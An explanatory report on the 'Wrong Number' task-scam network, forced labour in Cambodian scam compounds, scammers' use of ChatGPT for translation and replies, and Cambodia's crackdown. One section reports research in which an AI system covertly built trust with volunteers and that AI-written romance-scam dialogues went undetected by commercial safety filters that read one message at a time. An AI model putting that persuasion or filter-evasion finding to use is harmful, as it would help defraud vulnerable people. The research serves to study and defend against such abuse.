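There is much less evidence against Hyesung Advertising. OpenAI said in its account of the Wrong Number case that public reporting had identified both Hyesung and LSSC as alleged task schemes, but OpenAI did not verify this itself.

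Hyesung's name alone does not show that it offered to pay for TikTok likes, though an advertising company would be a natural cover for such offers. None of the LSSC warnings or complaints described above mentions Hyesung, so the losses, blocked withdrawals and 10% demand linked to LSSC cannot be attributed to it. The two names may have belonged to one organisation, or the same people may have written messages for separate schemes.

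## Cambodia's scam compounds and how their workers use AI

A scam compound is a guarded site where organised crime groups house workers, many of them trafficked, who defraud people online. OpenAI's June 2025 report on Wrong Number mentions neither scam compounds nor forced labour. The evidence linking the network to a compound is its likely origin in Cambodia and Meta's later statement attributing very similar activity to a criminal scam centre there. Cambodia had so many compounds in 2025 that the Wrong Number scammers could well have worked in one. But some scammers work from rented flats or hotels, and some take the job willingly. The public evidence does not show whether the people using ChatGPT were free to leave.

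### How a compound works

Many workers arrive through a fraudulent job offer. Duncan Okindo, a 26-year-old from Kenya, accepted what a local recruitment agency said was a customer service job in Bangkok. He says kidnappers took him from the airport across the border to KK Park, a fortified complex in Myanmar, where he spent four months (Insurance Journal, *ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’*, 2025). Foreigners who come to Cambodia for a promised high salary can also have their passports taken on arrival (Marketplace, *Inside a Cambodian cyber scam compound*, 2026).

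Amnesty International's *Falling Through the Cracks* (2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence on conditions in Cambodia's scam compounds. Between July 2025 and April 2026, Amnesty interviewed 73 survivors from 16 countries, who between them had lived in 20 compounds. All had answered fraudulent job offers and then faced threats of violence if they refused to scam. All had suffered or witnessed torture or other ill-treatment, typically after someone tried to escape. Armed guards, often with guns or electric shock batons, stopped people from leaving. Six women described rape by managers or team leaders, or at a manager's direction.

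Amnesty sought out survivors to interview, so its findings do not show what share of all workers are captives. Associated Press' *Takeaways from AP's report on stranded workers after Cambodia's crackdown* (2026) says that some workers came to Cambodia knowing the work was illegal, and it gives an estimate of 100,000 scam workers in the country. allAfrica's *Afrique* (2026) puts the total for Southeast Asia at about 300,000 workers from nearly 70 countries and says that Africans may now be the largest group among those forced to scam.

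Debt helps keep workers in the compounds. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) draws on interviews with 145 insiders from scam compounds, mostly trafficking survivors but also managers, money launderers and AI specialists. Companies in the compounds had human-resources departments and formal training, like ordinary businesses. They also charged workers inflated prices for basic amenities, and one insider received a bill for "breathing seaside air". Workers were threatened with violence if they missed their quotas.

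*Inside the compounds of Asia's $10 billion scam industry* (Wu, 2025) describes trafficked workers who slept at work and spent 16 hours a day texting "hello" over and over. *How global scammers in Myanmar use US tech to fleece people* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man trafficked to a scam centre in Myanmar, had four days to make each target fall in love with a fictional Singaporean woman. He said he typically chatted with more than 100 people in a shift while supervisors patrolled with electric batons.

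Records that Koorimannil smuggled out show about 50,000 targets in a single month, or more than 1,600 a day. He said he chatted with far fewer people than that, so most of the targets probably received a message or two and never had a real conversation with him.

Workers who win a target's trust usually don't take the money themselves. Gressel and colleagues found that in one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% made first contact and kept up the scripted chats. The rest were senior staff, who handled the final push for money, as well as strategy, money laundering and technical systems. Insiders consistently said that compounds reserve the final stage for their most skilled people, because a mistake there can waste weeks of work.

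The Wrong Number scammers also passed recruits to a "mentor". This could reflect a similar division of labour, but one person can play several roles.

### What workers use ChatGPT for

In late 2024, Gressel and colleagues began asking interviewees about AI. All 34 insiders they interviewed after that reported using ChatGPT in their daily work. The insiders mainly used it to polish the tone of messages, translate them, and draft replies after pasting in a target's earlier messages. Translation let them reach targets who spoke Arabic, Cantonese, Spanish, Portuguese, French or Italian.

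This is close to what OpenAI saw in the Wrong Number accounts, where most requests were for translation. The interviews suggest that the Wrong Number network's use of AI was typical. They do not show that every compound uses ChatGPT, because the researchers found people through charities, survivor networks and existing contacts, and several interviewees could have come from the same compound.

Some compounds were also trying more ambitious uses of AI. Fewer than 35% of the 34 insiders described practices such as generating many variations of a "wrong number" greeting, sharing collections of successful prompts, or having one worker use AI to answer several targets at once. But at least three quarters described video fakery tools such as face-swapping software, which let a worker appear as the invented person on a short video call.

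Insiders said they had strict orders to avoid Chinese AI models because their bosses feared surveillance by the Chinese government. That rule was not universal, since at least one program sold to scammers included Chinese models. Di Girolamo said the companies selling such tools advertised heavily on Telegram and took payment in cryptocurrency.

Scammers who bought the specialised software that AP investigated took in tens of millions of dollars, according to the firm TRM Labs, which analysed cryptocurrency payments. The software didn't necessarily earn them that much, because compounds were already profitable before they had it and large operations are more likely to buy such tools.

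### Could AI replace the workers?

In the Myanmar division, 87% of the staff did scripted chat, the kind of work a large language model can do. Gressel and colleagues say 87% of scam labour in general could be automated, but one division is weak evidence for that. They had heard no reports of a compound automating a whole scam, or even the whole trust-building stage. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because using trafficked workers was still cheaper than paying an AI company for each message.

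To test whether AI could build trust, the researchers ran an experiment with 22 volunteers, mainly from a university community. Each volunteer chatted on WhatsApp with two partners for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. The volunteers believed both partners were people, but one was an AI system. Both partners followed a plan based on real scammers' playbooks but kept the conversations platonic. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

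The volunteers sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI. About 46% of them did what the AI asked, while 18% did what the human asked. In a questionnaire at the end, they also reported trusting the AI more, and the difference was statistically significant.

The percentages make the difference in compliance look more certain than it is, because only about ten people agreed to the AI's request and four to the human's. By a rough calculation, the gap passes the usual test of statistical significance only if everyone who agreed to the human's request also agreed to the AI's. The requests also differed, since the human recommended a puzzle app and the AI a productivity app, which some volunteers may have found more useful.

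The study also used university recruits with six hours of training as the human partners, rather than scammers. They took part as one of their regular work duties. A scam worker with months of practice, under threat of a beating, might do better. But the volunteers were probably more familiar with technology than many scam victims, which should have made the AI's task harder.

The experiment is only indirect evidence about task scams. Installing a free app is a much smaller step than sending someone $800, and the chats imitated a new friendship, not a job. Task scams rely more on early payouts than on affection. An AI that can keep up a friendly chat for a week could plausibly play the "trainer" who guides a recruit through the tasks, but the experiment didn't test this.

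The researchers also ran 250 AI-generated romance-baiting dialogues through standard safety filters from OpenAI, Google and Meta, and none of the filters correctly identified any of them as scams. OpenAI's filter flagged 18.8% of the dialogues, but always for the wrong reason, such as mistaking a friendly joke for harassment. The filters checked one message at a time, and most messages in a romance-baiting scam are harmless when read alone. Much of the translated text in the Wrong Number case is also harmless when read alone.

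The result of the cost comparison may change. Gressel and colleagues expected AI prices to fall and raids to make captive labour harder to rely on, and both would favour automation. Their interviews ended in 2025, before Cambodia's crackdown emptied many of the larger compounds.

### The network around Poipet

OpenAI's clearest link between ChatGPT accounts and forced labour comes from a different case, which it described in July 2026. That network of accounts was likely operating in or around Poipet, a Cambodian city that reporters have repeatedly linked to scam compounds and trafficking.

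The network ran several kinds of scam at once and often combined them. Some users posed as romantic partners before suggesting investments in cryptocurrency or gold. Others claimed to represent gambling sites with bonuses to give away, or posed as police officers collecting fines. They generated images of forged passports, legal notices and share-purchase confirmations. Some targets had to pay a deposit to unlock a reward, as in a task scam.

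Some users also used ChatGPT to help manage the workforce. They used it to keep records of workers' debts, salary deductions, disciplinary fines and loan repayments, and to translate discussions about work permits and expired visas. They also used it to make social media adverts for "chatter" jobs in Poipet that promised flights, accommodation, meals and visas. Some conversations referred to apparent detention, escape attempts and whether trafficked people could face criminal charges for scamming.

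The records of loans and deductions, together with the talk of detention and escape, closely match what survivors describe, though a legitimate employer might also keep such records. OpenAI said it could not determine any individual worker's circumstances.

The scammers' messages suggested that they had dealt with hundreds of targets and that some victims had lost thousands of dollars each. OpenAI could not verify those losses and does not know the total.

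OpenAI published nothing comparable about the workers in the Wrong Number case. This absence is only weak evidence that they were free, because the accounts OpenAI found may have belonged only to people who dealt with recruits. A manager could have kept any debt records outside ChatGPT, or in an account OpenAI never connected to the network.

### Cambodia's crackdown

Cambodia began its largest campaign against scam compounds in July 2025, a month after OpenAI published the Wrong Number case. The government issued a nine-point order and promised to dismiss officials who failed to act. Nearly a year later, it was still unclear who had been held accountable, according to Khaosod English's *Cambodia vowed to fire officials who failed to stop scam centres* (2026).

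The government says it has deported 13,039 foreigners, begun prosecuting 1,089 people and closed over 250 scam centres, according to Amnesty International. Amnesty found evidence that the authorities had intervened at only 24 of the 86 compounds it had identified by the end of April 2026. At another seven, people escaped or left in large numbers with no reported police presence.

These figures do not necessarily contradict each other, because different groups count different things.

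| Who counted | Number | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Amnesty International | 86 | Compounds in Cambodia where it found evidence of captivity or other abuses |
| CyberScamMonitor, a watchdog cited by the Associated Press | 182 | Confirmed scam locations in Cambodia, with evidence of about 300 |
| Cambodian government | More than 250 | "Scam centres" it says it shut |

The government may have raided many places that were not on Amnesty's list, and Amnesty acknowledges that it may have missed some interventions. But CNA's *Cambodia to target scam 'masterminds' as critics question crackdown's effectiveness* (2026) notes that the government has not published a full list of the sites it raided, so outsiders cannot check its total.

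Amnesty found that abuses continued at three of the 24 compounds where the authorities had intervened. In at least four cases, managers moved workers before the police arrived, probably after a warning. One survivor, whom Amnesty calls Winta, was in a compound in Chrey Thum in early 2026 when managers told her that police were coming and drove her across the country to another site near Poipet. Another survivor said a car with military number plates led the way.

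Amnesty International's *Cambodia* (2026), the press release for the report, adds that a dozen casinos linked to scam compounds received state approval during the crackdown. It also says that police had arrested several high-profile gang leaders as part of the campaign.

Cambodia's top anti-scam official replied that the networks now operated across borders, with organisers far beyond the reach of local police, according to The Star's *‘The masterminds are abroad’* (2026). This may well be true of some organisers, but it does not explain how managers inside Cambodia knew when police were coming.

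### Did any compounds remain?

Officials made increasingly confident claims about the campaign until August 2026. In February, a senior minister said that scam activity had fallen by half and that the problem would be resolved by April, according to The Straits Times' *Cambodia scam centres persist despite crackdown, report says* (2026). In August, the government announced that there were "currently no online scam compounds remaining in the country", as quoted in Le's *Cambodia’s Scam Crackdown Has Failed to Stop the Industry’s Global Spread* (2026). By September, officials were claiming only that they had eliminated the large compounds.

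There is good evidence that many large sites emptied. Marketplace visited one in Kandal province that had been abandoned in January. The scammers had left behind call scripts, American SIM cards and notes on how to charm a victim. The government said it had found more than 3,700 computers and 11,000 mobile phones there. At the Indonesian embassy, 12,940 people asked for help getting home, and China said it had repatriated more than 20,000 workers linked to scam centres.

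Amnesty's research ended in April, so it cannot disprove a claim about August. Later reporting suggests the August statement was misleading even if few large compounds were left. Le found that bosses had quickly moved to hotels, restaurants and apartments in Cambodia and abroad, and that recruiters were still advertising Cambodian scam jobs on Telegram. In June, an Interpol analyst told Bloomberg that compounds were splitting into smaller operations, some in residential areas.

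The crackdown also left many workers stranded. Former workers told AP that they had slept in the streets because the government banned people from housing them, and hundreds were still stranded in November 2026. Cambodia's information minister said the authorities screened everyone to separate victims from perpetrators. Yet none of Amnesty's 73 interviewees had been recognized as a trafficking victim, although Amnesty judged that all met the international definition. People without money or a passport are easy to recruit again, and some have ended up in another compound, often against their will.

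### Moving abroad

Police in other countries have found scammers who appear to have left Cambodia. Sri Lankan police arrested more than 1,000 foreigners for suspected cybercrime in the first months of 2026, and authorities blamed Chinese crime groups relocating from Cambodia and Myanmar. In October, police in Vietnam charged 88 foreigners over romance scams run from a rented hotel with equipment and data from Cambodia.

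Ngo Minh Hieu, a Vietnamese scam investigator, told Le that a 15-person operation in Vietnam would cost less than $4,000 to set up, since scripts, stolen data and money laundering are for sale on Telegram. Analysts also see more experienced scammers applying for jobs voluntarily. A small team of willing workers needs no guarded compound, so finding fewer compounds does not necessarily mean less fraud.

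### American sanctions and prosecutions

The United States has focused more on the people who own and finance the industry. In 2025, it issued 146 sanctions tied to fraud operations in Cambodia, according to Marketplace. Late that year, American prosecutors indicted the Chinese-born founder of a Cambodian conglomerate over a huge cryptocurrency scam. That November, the Justice Department set up a Scam Center Strike Force to pursue Chinese organised crime groups in the region. Americans lose an estimated $10 billion a year to scams from Southeast Asia, including task scams and many other kinds of fraud.

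AP and Amnesty say foreign pressure helped bring about Cambodia's crackdown. In October 2026, Cambodia said it had seized assets worth $1 billion from one alleged scam network and asked Interpol to help find 29 ringleaders. But according to AP, the government has shown no evidence of acting against the Cambodian politicians and business figures accused of protecting the industry. The US Congress has called for sanctions on these people, including relatives of the prime minister.
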